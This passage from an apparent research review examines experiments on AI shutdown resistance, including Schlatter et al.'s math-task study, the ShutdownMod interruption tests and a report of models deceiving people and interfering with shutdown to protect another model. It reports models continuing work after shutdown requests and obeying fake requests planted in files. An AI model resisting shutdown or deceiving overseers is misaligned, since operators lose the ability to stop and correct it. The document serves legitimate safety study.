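Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their Usefulness score differs from ordinary usefulness. They chose it because a score based on total coins would reward a preference for longer runs. They expect neutral agents in the real world to behave like people who are certain they can't change when they will die but still pursue their goals, and they plan to test this. That expectation is reasonable when the agent's work doesn't depend on keeping itself running, but less convincing for a robot that has to recharge its battery.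 If running out of power counts as shutdown, a neutral robot won't spend effort on recharging unless its goal directly rewards it.

Thorstad also doubts that the problem is serious enough to justify the trade-off. An earlier theorem by Thornley implies that, under certain assumptions, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will prevent shutdown. Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out the shutdown request. Being asked to stop is evidence that continuing could be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has a reason to comply. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. Thorstad also rejects Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that goals are equally likely, since a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one.

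Thornley and colleagues describe neutrality as a second line of defense in case agents learn the wrong goals. Such agents may care little about what people want, so they might not comply with a request. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely training is to produce such agents.

### Language models with unfinished work

Researchers can test language models by varying what shutdown would interrupt, without setting a discount factor. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, did this with a series of math problems. According to Thorstad's summary, they told thirteen models partway through the series that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown, and counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

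With no instruction to accept shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted it between 88 and 95 percent of the time. When the user told them to comply, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 percent when it was told to comply even if that interrupted its work, and to 2 percent when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

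Schlatter and colleagues found that models resisted shutdown up to 97 percent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. BlueDot Impact, which ran a replication, notes that models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) than when it was in the user's message. In BlueDot's 100 runs, o4-mini resisted about 15 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent in the original experiment. The two results are compatible given the small sample.

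The researchers at Palisade Research told ScienceAlert that a drive to complete the assigned task was a more likely explanation for the resistance than a will to survive. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) argue that the models had received two conflicting instructions without a clear indication of which mattered more. When they told Gemini that obeying shutdown was more important than the math task, it complied in all 1,000 samples. Resistance also disappeared when shutdown came only after the model had finished its task.

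That last result is more informative. According to the earlier table of predictions, a model with a separate drive to stay on should still resist when survival no longer helps with its task, and these models did not. Thorstad adds that clearly instructed models also did not resist when they learned that operators would wipe the system and replace it with a more capable one. This also counts against self-preservation as the explanation, because a patient agent has more reason to resist replacement than a brief interruption. But the instructions were so clear that obedience may have hidden a weak preference for staying on. Gemini also often suspected that the situation was a puzzle or a trick, so its behavior might differ in real use.

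### Interrupting agents at different points

Schlatter and colleagues used a single task. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work. They tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 recordings, 63,000 tests in all. The recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (programming) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developer conversations. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from an authorized operator.

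Models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat. The highest rate was 11.7 percent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench. In an earlier version of the test without signatures, the rates on Terminal-Bench were 47.5 percent for the same Qwen model and 23 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5, whose rate in the main test was zero.

A request that cancels the task comes closest to removing the value of finishing it, because it tells the agent that nobody will use its work. This request produced the lowest rate in all three datasets. On SWE-chat, the rate was 0.3 percent for cancellation, compared with 2.7 percent for a plain instruction to stop. This fits the idea that models continue in order to finish the task. But a message from a manager, which left the value of the task unchanged, had a rate of only 0.4 percent, so the low rate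 for cancellation may be due more to the wording of the request than to the task's loss of value.

Biyani and colleagues also used another model to classify the reasons that models gave for continuing.

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
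| No reason given | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |

On SWE-bench, the rate of non-compliance rose from 0.3 percent for requests near the start of a recording to 1.2 percent for those near the end, and more models said they were almost done. On Terminal-Bench, the rate peaked at 4.5 percent near the middle and fell to 1.9 percent at the end. Much of the change came from Qwen, whose rate fell from 21.6 to 2.9 percent as it became less likely to call requests suspicious. On SWE-chat, the rate barely changed. The trend therefore depends partly on how much a model trusts the request, which is unrelated to its time horizon.

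Compliance can also reflect how readily a model follows any instruction. When requests carried no signatures, Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with 96 percent of genuine requests on Terminal-Bench, but it also stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests that the researchers placed in files or query results. Qwen, the least compliant model on genuine requests there, stopped for none of the fake ones.

### Why unfinished work is an imperfect measure

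Even if every model trusted the request, the way resistance changes with the amount of work left wouldn't reveal a model's horizon, because the same agent could resist more or less near the end depending on when its reward arrives. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 gets a reward of 1 only when it finishes. That reward is worth 0.12 now with 20 steps left and 0.81 with two steps left, so the agent has more reason to resist near the end. If it instead gets 1 at every step, it loses 8.8 if shut down with 20 steps left and 1.9 with two steps left, so it has more reason to resist near the beginning. Biyani and colleagues also warn that the position of a request in a recording doesn't measure how much work the agent has completed.

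Having unfinished work is also different from having options to lose. A model solving math problems has one assigned goal, and shutdown stops it from reaching that goal. The experimenters don't vary how many other futures it could choose among if it kept running. A model that continues may be giving the user's first instruction, to solve the problems, more weight than the second, to allow shutdown.

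ShutdownMod tests whether a model complies once a request arrives, not whether it would try to prevent the request. A model that persuaded its operator never to ask would pass every test. The models also pursue goals that users gave them, so the results don't show how they would act on goals learned in training.

### Several behaviors in the same agent

None of these experiments varies an agent's horizon or stakes while measuring two or more convergent behaviors, though some come close. Davaripour (2026) notes in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* that Perez and colleagues measured two of the behaviors with questionnaires in 2023. Larger models expressed stronger preferences for preserving their goals, and models with more training on human feedback expressed stronger preferences for avoiding shutdown. These links to different changes are some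 evidence against a single source for the two behaviors. But neither was a change of horizon, and stated preferences may not predict actions.

Davaripour tried to weaken only shutdown avoidance by adjusting a small model's internal activations while it answered. The adjustment changed four of 272 answers about shutdown from staying on to stopping, and none on unrelated control tasks. So few changes are weak evidence about whether the behavior can be isolated, and the control tasks didn't measure other convergent behaviors.

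Fortune (2026) reported an experiment in which seven models deceived people and interfered with shutdown to protect another model. Concern for their own survival doesn't directly explain this, and the report doesn't describe any change in time horizon.

Researchers could run a more direct test in the DReST gridworlds by adding a tool like the one in the earlier example, training agents at several values of γ with and without DReST, and recording how often they delay shutdown and how often they fetch the tool. If one calculation explains both behaviors, an agent's γ should predict when each disappears under ordinary reward. DReST should affect only how often agents delay shutdown.
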